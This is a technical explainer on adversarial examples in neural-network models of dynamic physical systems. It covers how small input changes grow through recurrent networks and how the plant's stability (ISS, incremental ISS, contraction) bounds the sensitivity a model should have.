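# Adversarial examples in learned models of dynamic systems, and why the stability of the plant matters

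## Learned models of plants, and what an adversarial example is for them

System identification is the part of control engineering that builds mathematical models of physical systems, called plants, from measurements. A plant may be an aircraft structure, a ship, a set of tanks or a brake. It has inputs, such as a rudder angle or an inlet flow, and outputs that respond to them over time. Traditionally, an engineer writes down the equations that describe the plant's physics and fits the unknown constants to data. A neural network can replace these equations by learning the plant's response from recorded inputs and outputs alone. The result is a learned model.

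A learned model can be accurate on ordinary signals and still be badly wrong on a signal that differs very little from an ordinary one. In image recognition, where this effect first drew wide attention, researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The idea also applies to models of plants, but the definition has to change because the input and output are whole signals and a real plant also reacts when its input changes. A large reaction in the model is therefore a fault only if the plant would have reacted differently, which depends on how stable the plant is.

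### Recurrent networks as plant models

Most learned models of plants fit a form that control engineers already use for equations of motion, the state-space form:

$$x(t+1)=f(x(t),u(t)),\qquad y(t)=g(x(t),u(t)).$$

Here $t$ counts samples, $u$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $x$ is the state, a list of numbers that holds everything about the past that still matters. For a cart on a spring, the state is the cart's position and speed. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* that a network's state generally has no physical meaning and typically has more entries than the plant's state.

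A network of this form is a recurrent network, because each state feeds into the next. The plain version computes

$$x(t+1)=\tanh(Ax(t)+Bu(t)+b),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+Du(t),$$

where training sets the matrices and the vector $b$, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long records, since the gradient that training follows tends to vanish or explode on its way back through many time steps.

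The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step from the current input and its hidden state. It also carries a second vector, the cell state. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so a value near 1 keeps an entry and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate scales the new content, and the output gate scales what passes from the cell state to the hidden state, which determines the output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses a single state vector and two gates, so it has fewer weights to train. Its next state is a weighted average of the old state and a new candidate. One gate sets the proportions of this average, and the other sets how much of the old state is used to compute the candidate.

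Engineers turned to these networks largely for their memory. The older practice was to train a feedforward network, which has no state, to predict the next output from past measurements, and Bonassi and colleagues report a consensus that such predictors represent long-term behaviour poorly. Recurrent networks also spare the engineer a good deal of physics. Frank, Aspandi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Recurrent Neural Network to Identify Ship Motion in Open Water*, trained an LSTM and two plain recurrent networks, one of them with constrained weights, on the motion of a patrol ship under wind and waves. The networks received six input signals, which described the wind and the commands to two rudder propellers, and no hydrodynamics at all. (The ship was itself a computer simulation, which matters for what one can check, as will appear below.)

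The most direct use of a learned model is simulation, where an engineer tries out a manoeuvre on the model instead of the ship. A second use is model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly optimizes future inputs on the model and applies the first of them to the plant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists nonlinear MPC among the control methods that go with neural network models. A learned model can also serve as a virtual sensor, which estimates a quantity that no instrument measures directly. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) uses a data set with a similar task, in which a network takes 16 features of a simulated naval gas turbine and estimates how far the compressor and the turbine have decayed.

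### One-step prediction and simulation

In one-step prediction, the model receives the outputs measured so far and estimates the next one. In simulation, it receives only the inputs and computes each new state from its own previous state.

Simulation is much harder than one-step prediction. The water level in a large tank barely moves in a tenth of a second, so at that sampling rate a model that just repeats the last measurement predicts the next one very well, even though it contains no knowledge of the tank. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for practitioners, makes the same point about simple linear models and adds that a good predictor can fail completely as a simulator. According to *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), the model's own features are hard to recognize in its one-step predictions because fresh measurements enter at each step.

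*Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) reports the errors of one model in both one-step prediction and simulation. The model was a small network that regresses the output on past inputs and outputs, and the oscillator is a standard nonlinear test system. On the validation data, the mean squared error was 0.000058 one step ahead and 0.001 in simulation, about 17 times as much. This was a mild case, because the simulation still followed the plant. In general, simulation amounts to prediction infinitely many steps ahead, and *Grammar-based Representation and Identification of Dynamical Systems* (2018) cites earlier findings that for nonlinear systems, simulation error is more sensitive than prediction error to faults in the model. However, training a model to minimize simulation error is a harder optimization problem.

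The difference between one-step prediction and simulation is fundamental for adversarial examples because new measurements correct the model only in one-step prediction. In simulation, a disturbance that enters the state at one step carries over to the next, where it may be smaller or larger.

### Recorded signals and signals not yet seen

The model is trained on records of the plant in operation. In the usual routine, as Bonassi and colleagues describe it, the engineer cuts the record into shorter, partly overlapping sequences and splits them at random into training, validation and test sets. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error on the training sequences and stops when the error on the validation sequences no longer falls. The engineer then evaluates the trained model on the test sequences, often by dividing the size of the simulation error by the size of the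 measured output (NRMSE).

All three sets come from the same experiments, so a good score shows only that the model handles inputs like the ones used in those experiments. Models are usually meant to handle other inputs, so some authors test on data from outside the training conditions. Frank and colleagues did this for the ship. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, did it for a chain of four carts joined by springs and dampers, where the network had to reproduce the position of the last cart from the force on the first. They trained on forces with a standard deviation of 3 newtons and tested with weaker and stronger ones.

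This is a better test, but it is still finite. Revay and colleagues trained on 100 records of 1,000 samples each. Each input signal is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and 100 points cover little of it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that testing a model on known cases describes its behavior on those cases and guarantees nothing about other perturbations. Those untested perturbations are the ones that matter for a plant that can sink or overheat.

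### Adversarial examples without a class boundary

Write $S(u)$ for the whole output signal that the model produces from the input signal $u$, starting from a fixed state. An adversarial example is then a signal $\tilde u$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde u}\ \|S(\tilde u)-y_{\text{ref}}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde u-u\|\le\varepsilon .$$

An adversarial example is the input signal, among all those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a normal one, that drives the model's output furthest from a reference output $y_{\text{ref}}$. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) define attacks on networks without memory this way in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, and the same definition applies to signals. Their reference is either the model's own output at the unchanged input or the true output. They prefer the true output where it is available, because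 the output of an inaccurate model is a poor reference.

The maximum always exists for ordinary networks, so every model has adversarial examples in this sense, even very good ones. The definition can be used to judge a model only once someone states how much deviation is too much. Bonassi and colleagues give the example of a water tank, where a small variation of the inlet flow should not make the predicted level change abruptly. What counts as abrupt is an engineering decision that can't be read off the network or the data. A change of two centimetres may be harmless when the tank is half full but serious when it is nearly full.

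A classifier assigns a score to each class and picks the highest, so an attack succeeds when another class overtakes the winner. The gap between the two top scores therefore serves as a margin. Brau and colleagues show that if $L$ limits how fast the scores can change with the input, no perturbation with Euclidean length below the gap divided by $\sqrt2\,L$ can change the chosen class. Classification also has an agreed right answer, since a slightly altered picture of a cat should still be classified as a cat. Regression has neither the margin nor the agreed answer. Nguyen and Raff note that the provable defences for classifiers require small perturbations to cause no change, whereas in regression the output has to change when the input does. A regression model that reacts less than the true function has therefore failed to learn that function.

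### The size of a signal, and the gain

The definition leaves open how to measure the distance between two signals. One measure is the root sum of squares over time, the $\ell_2$ norm:

$$\|u\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t |u(t)|^2}.$$

The other is the peak, $\max_t|u(t)|$. A sensor offset of 0.1 that lasts for 400 samples and a single spike of height 2 both have a root sum of squares of 2, but the spike's peak is twenty times larger. If the offset persists, its root sum of squares keeps growing with the length of the record while its peak stays at 0.1. The peak is thus the natural measure for an instrument with a specified accuracy of ±0.1, and the root sum of squares suits disturbances of limited total energy. For a record of $N$ samples, the root sum of squares is at least the peak and at most $\sqrt N$ times the peak, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other, though a loose one when $N$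 is large. When inputs have different units, as wind speed and rudder angle do, Gupta and colleagues scale each input by its standard deviation before measuring anything.

With the root sum of squares in hand, one number can summarize how sensitive a model is. The gain is

$$\gamma=\sup_{u_a\neq u_b}\frac{\|S(u_a)-S(u_b)\|}{\|u_a-u_b\|},$$

the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of input signals. Both runs start from the same state, a condition that *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) states explicitly. Control engineers call this number the incremental $\ell_2$ gain, and mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant of the map from input signal to output signal. It answers the adversarial question at once, if only as an upper limit: a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves the model's output by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$.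 For the chain of carts, a gain of 0.5 metres per newton would mean that a force perturbation of size 2 newtons shifts the predicted position by at most 1 metre in root sum of squares, and therefore by at most 1 metre at any single instant.

Frank and colleagues also define an ordinary gain, which measures amplification by comparing the size of an output with the size of its input. A small ordinary gain does not protect a model against adversarial examples, which is why the incremental gain matters here. For example, the output of the memoryless model $y=u\sin(50u)$ is never larger than its input, so its ordinary gain is at most 1, yet near $u=1$ a small change in input produces a change in output about 48 times as large.

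The gain also has a weakness, because it covers every possible pair of signals, including signals the plant will never receive. Nguyen and Raff object that a single global limit has to accommodate the steepest part of the true function and so gives little information about the flatter parts. An adversarial example, by contrast, is defined relative to one particular normal signal. A model may have a large gain because of some remote region and still behave well around every signal used in practice.

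### Does the plant receive the change as well?

Suppose the ship model receives a wind-speed signal that is 1 metre per second above the normal one for a minute. If the wind really was stronger, the ship also moved differently, and a correct model has to follow that change. If the anemometer read too high, the ship moved as it would have anyway, and any reaction by an otherwise accurate model is an error. The correct output therefore differs between the two cases, even though the model receives the same input.

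In the first situation, a *real input change*, the plant and model both receive $\tilde u$, and the reference is the plant's response to $\tilde u$. In the second, a *corrupted measurement*, the plant receives $u$ but the model receives $\tilde u$, and the reference is the plant's response to $u$. A related distinction appears in the general plant equations in Schoellig and colleagues' tutorial, which have one term for disturbances that act on the plant's state and another for noise that affects only the measured output.

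The same distinction appears in the theory of classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions of an adversarial example in use, each of which compares the model's prediction at the changed input with something different. The "error region" definition compares it with the correct output at the changed input, which matches a real input change. The "corrupted instance" definition compares it with the correct output at the original input, which matches a corrupted measurement. The "prediction change" definition compares it with the model's prediction at the original input and does not use the correct output. The gain is a measure of this third kind. The paper formulates all three definitions for classifiers and states that they extend directly to other measures of error.

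An attack on a learned model can be scored against the original true value or against the true response to the perturbed input. The choice often doesn't matter for pictures, because a perturbation too small to notice does not change what the picture shows, but it can matter a great deal for plants. Much of the literature on regression does not discuss it. Nguyen and Raff score their attacks against the original true value, and they concede in a footnote that this assumes the perturbation has no meaningful effect on the true response, which they call "not absolutely true". The assumption holds exactly when only a measurement is corrupted, but when the real input changes, the true response can change by any amount, depending on the plant.

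Authors have a practical reason to avoid the error-region comparison. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that it typically can't be measured, because nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs. For a plant, one could in principle obtain these labels by applying the perturbed signal and recording the response. This takes a few seconds on a simulated ship, but on a real one it means sending a rudder command designed to cause trouble.

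### Where a perturbation comes from

An "attack" may be deliberate, as when someone tampers with a data link, but Brau and colleagues use the word for brevity and note that nothing in their theory requires intent. Noise can also cause the perturbation, although random noise is seldom in the worst direction. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on a network that estimates flight arrival times. At equal perturbation size, their attack moved the output more than four times as far as random noise did. On a data set of shellfish ages, the factor was at least twelve. Tests with random noise therefore provide only limited reassurance. Sensor drift is a greater concern than noise because it pushes in one direction for a long time, and a model in simulation can accumulate the effect.

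Of the input sources that are not attackers, an optimizer is the most similar to one. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller searches for the input signal with the best predicted output. If the model predicts a better output than the plant would produce for some input the search can reach, the search is likely to select that input, and the controller then applies it to the plant.

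## How a small input change grows inside a recurrent network

A perturbation, whatever its cause, can affect the later outputs of a recurrent network only through the state. As long as the perturbation is small, the chain rule is enough to follow it from step to step.

### One factor per time step

Take the model $x(t+1)=f(x(t),u(t))$, $y(t)=g(x(t),u(t))$ and add a small change $\delta u(s)$ to the input at a single time $s$. The next state then changes by $\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}(s)\,\delta u(s)$. From there on the input is the normal one again, and each step multiplies the state difference by the state Jacobian $J_k=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(k)$, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. The output at a later time $t$ therefore changes by

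$$\delta y(t)\approx\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}(t)\;J_{t-1}J_{t-2}\cdots J_{s+1}\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}(s)\;\delta u(s).$$

If the input changes at many times, the contributions add up.

The product in the middle has about one factor for each step between cause and effect, so small departures from 1 matter. If every factor is the number 0.99, 0.004% of the disturbance remains after 1,000 steps. If every factor is 1.01, the disturbance grows to 21,000 times its original size. If every factor is 1, its size doesn't change. In an LSTM, a forget gate near 1 puts a factor near 1 on the direct path through the cell state.

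For matrices, one might hope to read the growth off the eigenvalues of the individual Jacobians, but these can mislead. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

have only zero eigenvalues, and repeating either one wipes out any difference within two steps. A network whose Jacobian alternates between them can enlarge a difference fourfold every two steps. A safer quantity is the norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If every Jacobian has a norm of at most 0.9, the product shrinks at least as fast as the powers of 0.9.

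### A linear model that is slightly wrong

Suppose a plant obeys $x(t+1)=0.99x(t)+0.01u(t)$ and training produces the model $x(t+1)=0.999x(t)+0.01u(t)$. The output of each is its state. From the same state and input, their next states differ by $0.009x(t)$, less than one percent of the state. Ordinary sensor noise could hide this difference.

Under a constant input $u$, the plant settles where $x=0.99x+0.01u$, which gives $x=u$. The model settles at $x=10u$. The plant therefore has a gain of 1 for slow inputs, and the model has a gain of 10. Neither amplifies fast inputs more than slow ones, so these are also their maximum gains over all input signals. The effect of a single input change falls to 37 percent of its initial size after 100 steps in the plant but only after 1,000 steps in the model, so the effects of far more past inputs add up in the model.

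If the coefficient is 1.001 instead of 0.999, the one-step difference is $0.011x$, which is only slightly larger, but the model no longer has a finite gain. The table shows how far the output has moved some time after a constant input change of 0.01.

| Coefficient of $x$ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (the plant) | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
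| 1.001 | 0.011 | 0.17 | 15 |

A test on short records would cover only the first column, and a test with fast inputs could also miss the fault. For a sine input with a period of 20 samples, the plant and the 0.999 model both settle to an output amplitude of about 0.032 times the input amplitude. Their outputs never differ by more than about 3 percent of the output amplitude, so the model would score well on such records.

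### The same product in training

A weight acts at every time step, so a small change to it disturbs the state at every step, much as a persistent input change does. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights is the sum over $s$ of the expression above, with $\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}$ replaced by the derivative of $f$ with respect to the weights, plus a term for any weights in the output function. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) gives the derivative in this form. If the product of Jacobians grows with the number of steps, the training gradient can grow with it, which is known as the exploding gradient problem.

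*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that gradients in a plain tanh network can explode only if the norm of the recurrent weight matrix is above 1. The paper states this condition for the largest eigenvalue, but the step of its proof that bounds the product of Jacobians needs the norm. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) reports measurements of this product for a simulated robot controlled by a neural network. With one random set of network weights, the gradients exploded. When the same weights were divided by 100, many eigenvalues of the Jacobians were close to 1, the product hardly grew, and the gradients stayed moderate.

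As a remedy, Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping the gradient, which means rescaling it whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps the optimizer from taking a huge step but does not directly change the Jacobians. A network can therefore train smoothly and still amplify input changes, so smooth training is weak evidence of low sensitivity.

Ribeiro and colleagues derived upper bounds on how rough the training loss can be as a function of the weights. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the model can enlarge a joint difference in state and weights, and let $N$ be the length of the record. If $L$ is below 1, the bound on the slope of the loss does not depend on $N$. At $L=1$ the bound grows in proportion to $N$, and above 1 it grows like $L^{2N}$. The bound on the curvature grows faster, like $N^3$ at $L=1$ and like $L^{3N}$ above it. Because these are upper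 bounds, the loss can still be smooth when $L$ is above 1. As an example, they multiplied the weights of an LSTM with two cells and no input by a common factor. For factors between about 0.9 and 1.45, the network behaved chaotically and the loss had many local minima.

Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues also made this point about plant models in *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification* (2019). They tried to recover the single constant $\theta$ of the logistic map, $y(k)=\theta\,y(k-1)\,(1-y(k-1))$, from 200 noise-free samples. The map is chaotic at the true value of 3.78, and the optimizer got stuck near its starting guess in all 15 attempts. When they split the simulation into stretches of two samples and required each stretch to begin where the last one ended, all 15 attempts succeeded. The map was still chaotic, but the product of derivatives could not grow much over such short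 stretches.

In the same paper's pendulum example, only the plant's operating region changes. On a record of small swings around the hanging position, the ordinary method found the right constants from most starting guesses. It failed on a record near the upright position, where a controller kept the pendulum from falling, and on one with full rotations.

Stable networks have a milder version of the problem. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes a "curse of memory", in which a network's state becomes more sensitive to the weights the longer the network retains information, even when every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is below 1. In the linear example, raising the coefficient by 0.0001 moves the settled output for $u=1$ from 1 to 1.01 in the plant's equation, but from 10 to 11.1 in the model's. The model's memory is ten times as long, which makes it ten times as sensitive to inputs and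 about a hundred times as sensitive to the coefficient. Long memory therefore makes slow plants difficult to model accurately and also makes their models easy to disturb through the input.

### A bounded state is no protection

Because tanh limits the state, a tanh network's state can't grow to 15 as the linear model's did, but the network can still be very sensitive to small input changes.

Without input, the network $x(t+1)=\tanh(2x(t)+u(t))$ has rest points at 0 and at about +0.96 and −0.96. Near 0 the Jacobian is 2, so the state's distance from 0 doubles at every step until the tanh curve flattens. If the network starts at 0 and receives an input of one millionth at a single step, it arrives near +0.96 within about 25 steps. An input of minus one millionth sends it to −0.96. A difference of two millionths between the inputs therefore leads to a lasting difference of about 1.9 between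 the outputs. Smaller inputs of opposite sign produce the same difference later, so the gain is infinite even though the state stays between −1 and 1.

Replacing the 2 with 0.5 gives the network $x(t+1)=\tanh(0.5x(t)+u(t))$. The slope of tanh is still at most 1, so an input change of size $d$ at one step moves the next state by at most $d$, the following one by at most $d/2$, then $d/4$, and so on. These shifts add up to at most $2d$. A change of size $d$ that persists also shifts the state by at most $2d$ at any time, and the gain is at most 2. Both networks have bounded outputs, but the one with the 2 has infinite gain, so a bounded output does not guarantee low sensitivity.

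A rest point's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Pascanu and colleagues used a one-unit network with a recurrent weight of 5 to show that crossing the boundary between two basins is enough to make gradients explode. The 2 in the example above is therefore not unusual.

Some tasks need such boundaries, so we can't just forbid them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe long-term memory in terms of attractors, the rest points, cycles or more complicated sets that nearby states approach and then stay in. A network with several attractors can keep a piece of information indefinitely by settling in one of them. In a contracting network, trajectories from any two starting states converge exponentially under the same input. Such a network has only one rest point for each constant input, so while that input is held, it gradually loses all information about what came before.

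They tested how this affects accuracy by training three networks to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. An ordinary LSTM reached a mean squared error of 0.0048, and a network with all recurrent eigenvalues fixed at magnitude 1 reached 0.0041. An LSTM constrained to remain contracting throughout training ended at 0.49. A sine wave of amplitude 1 has a mean square of 0.5, so this last network did about as well as one that always outputs zero.

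In a second task, the networks had to report the order of two symbols that appeared within the first 49 positions of a longer sequence. At a length of 200, the ordinary LSTM was always right, while the contracting one scored 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. At 300, the ordinary LSTM had also fallen to guessing, while the network with fixed eigenvalues still scored 99.5 percent. That network's weight matrix, at least, neither shrinks nor enlarges differences. A ban on growing products therefore lowers accuracy on tasks of this kind. Both tasks are artificial, though, and modeling a plant that always settles to the same output under a constant input doesn't require such memory.

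### Measuring growth around one trajectory

In the network with the factor 2, the Jacobian is 2 at the state 0 but only about 0.17 at +0.96. Once the state has settled there, each step shrinks a disturbance to about a sixth. A single number for the whole network hides this, so it helps to have a measure for one trajectory. The (largest) finite-time Lyapunov exponent is such a measure:

$$\lambda=\frac1T\ln\|J_{T-1}\cdots J_1J_0\|.$$

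The finite-time Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average growth rate per step, over $T$ steps, of the small disturbance to the starting state that grows fastest. At the state 0 the network has $\lambda=\ln 2\approx0.69$, and at +0.96 it has $\lambda\approx-1.8$. A trajectory that starts near 0 and settles at +0.96 has a positive exponent when $T$ is small and a negative one when $T$ is large, so $T$ needs to be reported with the exponent.

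Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, connect this exponent to adversarial examples. Their networks move points continuously through a plane and were trained to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. The exponent was largest in a narrow ridge along the border between the classes, where a small push changes the predicted class. They then added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. Applying it to the first fifth of the time interval widened the band of undecided points along the border without reducing accuracy. Applying it to the whole interval lowered the exponents almost everywhere but barely changed the classification, because the final layer compensated for the smaller movements.

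This evidence comes from a two-dimensional toy problem. The failed variant is still useful, because the exponent covers only the product of state Jacobians. It leaves out the output function and the accumulation of repeated disturbances. In the linear example, the exponent is about −0.01 for the plant and about −0.001 for the 0.999 model. Both are negative and look harmless, although the gains are 1 and 10, respectively.

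### Timing, and errors in the starting state

A perturbation can add a new disturbance at every step, and its total effect depends on whether the new ones reinforce what is left of the old ones. In the first-order example they always do if the input change keeps its sign, which makes a constant offset the worst case. A system that oscillates has a different worst case. One of the test systems in the identification paper by Ribeiro and colleagues is

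$$y(t)=1.8\,y(t-1)-0.95\,y(t-2)+0.1\,u(t-1).$$

After a push, the system's output swings with a period of about 16 samples, and each swing is about a third smaller than the one before. For inputs with a root sum of squares of 1, the equation gives an output root sum of squares of 0.83 for a single pulse, about 0.67 for a long-lasting constant offset, and about 5.2 for a long sine with a period of 16 samples. The sine produces a larger output because each push arrives in time with the swing left by earlier pushes. No input of this size produces a larger output, so 5.2 is the system's gain, which control engineers also call the H-infinity norm for linear systems. The difference between the pulse and the sine is greater when measured by peaks. A pulse of height 1 moves the output by at most 0.24, while a sine of amplitude 1 eventually moves it by 5.2.

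The spread-out perturbation is also harder to notice, because a sine with a root sum of squares of 1 over 1,600 samples has an amplitude of only 0.035. Testing a model with single spikes therefore gives little information about its worst case.

A nonlinear network has no fixed resonant frequency, because its Jacobians change along the trajectory. One can still collect the effects of the input at each time step on the output at each time step in one large matrix. To first order, the norm of this matrix is the largest possible amplification around that trajectory, and the corresponding singular vector is the input perturbation that achieves it. This perturbation is generally spread over many time steps.

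An error in the starting state propagates in nearly the same way as an input change, except that it enters only once and is multiplied by the full product $J_{t-1}\cdots J_0$. In practice such an error is almost always present, since nobody can measure the correct starting value of a hidden state. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways to deal with it. The engineer can start from a rough guess and discard the first samples, or treat the starting state as another unknown and fit it along with the weights. Discarding works only if the product shrinks, and the number of samples to discard depends on how fast it shrinks. The error takes about 460 steps to fall to one percent of its initial size with a coefficient of 0.99 and about 4,600 with 0.999, while with 1.001 it grows.

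Revay and colleagues keep the two effects apart in their definition of the gain, which allows two runs to start from different states $a$ and $b$:

$$\|y_a-y_b\|^2\le\gamma^2\|u_a-u_b\|^2+d(a,b).$$

The term $d(a,b)$ accounts for the difference between the starting states and is zero when they are equal. The effect of a model's starting state can fade over time even if the model still reacts strongly to small input changes, as the 0.999 model does.

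### Deep state-space forecasters

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a newer family of networks, deep state-space models, which stack many linear state-space systems with nonlinear layers in between. The model studied is Spacetime, a forecaster that receives the last $\ell$ values of a measured series (the look-back) and forecasts the next $h$ (the horizon). An encoder transforms the past values into a new sequence. A decoder processes this sequence and then continues on its own, predicting its next inputs instead of receiving real ones. As in simulation, nothing corrects the decoder during this second phase.

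The attacker alters only the measured values, so this is a case of corrupted measurement. To make the analysis tractable, Anand and Pappas consider one encoder layer and one decoder layer and treat the nonlinear parts as if they passed their input on unchanged. The forecast is then a matrix $H$ times the past values, with entries

$$H_{ij}=c\,F^{\,i}\sum_{m=0}^{n}R^{\,n-m}\,b\,(C A^{m}B),\qquad n=\ell-1-j.$$

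Here $A,B,C$ belong to the encoder. The decoder has an input vector $b$ and an output vector $c$. Its state matrix is $R$ while it reads the past and $F=R+bK$ while it forecasts, where $K$ is the feedback through which the decoder produces its own inputs. The index $i$ counts steps into the forecast, $j$ counts positions in the look-back, and $n$ is the number of steps from position $j$ to the end of the look-back. The norm of $H$ is the largest forecast error that a perturbation of size 1 can cause.

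Each power in this formula is a product of identical Jacobian matrices. In this special case, the eigenvalues determine long-run growth through the spectral radius, which is their largest absolute value. If the spectral radius of $A$ or $R$ exceeds 1, the bound on the adversarial error can grow exponentially with the look-back. If the spectral radius of $F$ exceeds 1, the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. A decoder can be stable while it processes past data but unstable once it runs on its own predictions, so both matrices need checking. Another bound grows with the square root of the number of decoder states.

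Anand and Pappas checked these dependences on a simplified linear predictor of a noisy sine wave, trained separately for each look-back and each horizon. The error under attack rose steadily with both. It barely changed with the number of decoder states, measuring 4.04 with 2 states, 4.10 with 3 and 4.11 with 6. That is a rise of less than 2 percent, while a bound proportional to the square root of the number of states would allow 73 percent.

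The experiments agree with the theory but only weakly test its main claim. In the look-back test, the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder can't explain the rise. In the horizon test, the decoder's radius with feedback was between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 for noticeable exponential growth over a short horizon. The size of $H$ could also explain both trends, because for a fixed system a longer look-back adds columns and a longer horizon adds rows, and neither can reduce the norm of $H$. A stronger test would hold both lengths fixed and move the spectral radius from below 1 to above it.

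The full nonlinear forecaster was vulnerable in their other experiments, whatever the exact cause. They trained it on hourly electricity consumption, with a look-back of 84 hours and a horizon of 12, and its forecasts were off by 6.5 percent on average. The attacker could change the past values as long as the changes did not trigger an alarm for suspicious data. Even after they retrained the forecaster on attacked data, attacks raised its mean absolute error from 46 on clean data to 225 when the alarm was a neural network, and to 108 when the alarm measured the size of the forecast error. The second alarm allowed only much smaller perturbations, but the error per unit of perturbation was higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.35 for the neural network.

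An attacker didn't need access to the network, because the forecaster is nearly linear for small changes. Scaling the past values up or down scales the forecast by about the same factor, and the attacker can estimate from past data how much scaling will avoid triggering the alarm. On a data set of river flows, this scaling attack raised the mean absolute error to 12.4, while an attack that followed the network's gradient raised it to 8.9. On counts of births in the United States, the scaling attack raised the error to 922 and the gradient attack raised it to 380. However, the gradient attack depends heavily on its step size, and in the electricity experiment the scaling attack only matched gradient attacks with small and moderate steps. These results show that an attacker needs little knowledge, but none of these figures is the worst error that a permitted perturbation could cause.

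## How the plant's stability sets the sensitivity a model may have

The attacks on the forecaster show how far a model's output can move, but whether that is too far depends on the plant. If a ship turns sharply after a slight rudder change, its model should too, while a model of an oven with thick walls should barely react. Control engineers describe such differences with several notions of stability, which limit different things.

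### Four notions of stability

Input-to-state stability (ISS) limits the size of the state:

$$|x(t)|\le\beta\big(|x(0)|,t\big)+\gamma_u\Big(\max_{s<t}|u(s)|\Big).$$

The function $\beta$ increases with the size of the starting state and decays to zero over time. The function $\gamma_u$ is zero for zero input and increases with the input's peak. An ISS system therefore has a bounded state whenever its input is bounded, and without input its state goes to zero.

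Such a system can still be extremely sensitive. One example is $x(t+1)=\tanh(2u(t)x(t))$. As long as the input stays within ±0.25, each step at least halves the state. With larger inputs, tanh keeps the state below 1, which is less than four times the input's peak. So the system is ISS, with $\beta=2^{-t}|x(0)|$ and $\gamma_u(s)=4s$. But under a constant input of 1, it becomes the network $x(t+1)=\tanh(2x(t))$ from the previous section. If the state starts at 0.5 and the input is tiny for one step and then 1 forever, the sign of the first input alone decides whether the state settles near +0.96 or −0.96, so the gain is again infinite.

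The same doubt can arise with gated networks. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) studies a gated design whose state goes to rest when it receives no input. Each step multiplies a squashed copy of the old state by a forget gate below 1 and adds bounded new content, which makes the network ISS whatever its weights are. But the gates also depend on the old state, so two runs with the same input but different starting states can have different gate values, and the design does not guarantee that the runs converge. The paper proves convergence under a condition that all of its trained networks violated. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so runs of some of these networks may converge anyway.

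Incremental ISS (δISS) limits the distance between two runs, $a$ and $b$:

$$|x_a(t)-x_b(t)|\le\beta\big(|x_a(0)-x_b(0)|,t\big)+\gamma_\delta\Big(\max_{s<t}|u_a(s)-u_b(s)|\Big).$$

Every δISS system is also ISS. Bonassi and colleagues stress that δISS has a practical benefit, because after a while the model's accuracy no longer depends on the hidden state's initial values.

δISS means that small input changes have small effects, but the effects need not be proportional to the changes. The system $x(t+1)=x(t)/\sqrt{x(t)^2+1}$, an example from Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, takes 99 steps to go from 1 to 0.1 and 9,999 steps to reach 0.01. If one adds an input $u(t)$ on the right, the system is δISS, yet a constant input of 0.0000005 eventually moves the state to about 0.01, which is 20,000 times as large. The ratio grows without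 limit as the input shrinks, so the gain is infinite here too.

Contraction rules out such slow convergence. In a contracting system, any two runs under the same input satisfy

$$|x_a(t)-x_b(t)|\le K\alpha^t\,|x_a(0)-x_b(0)|,\qquad \alpha<1.$$

The constant $K$ allows the difference between two states to grow temporarily. With the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, a difference of 1 in the second entry of the state becomes a difference of 2 in the first entry and only then halves at every step. *Upper Bounds on Peaks in Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Ahiyevich, Parsegov and Shcherbakov, 2018) studies this temporary growth, which can be large even in stable linear systems. One can prove contraction by finding a single matrix $P$ with only positive eigenvalues such that $J^\top PJ\preceq\alpha^2P$ for every possible Jacobian $J$ of the system (the sign $\preceq$ means that the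 right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues). Each step then multiplies the length $\sqrt{v^\top Pv}$ of every difference $v$ by at most $\alpha$.

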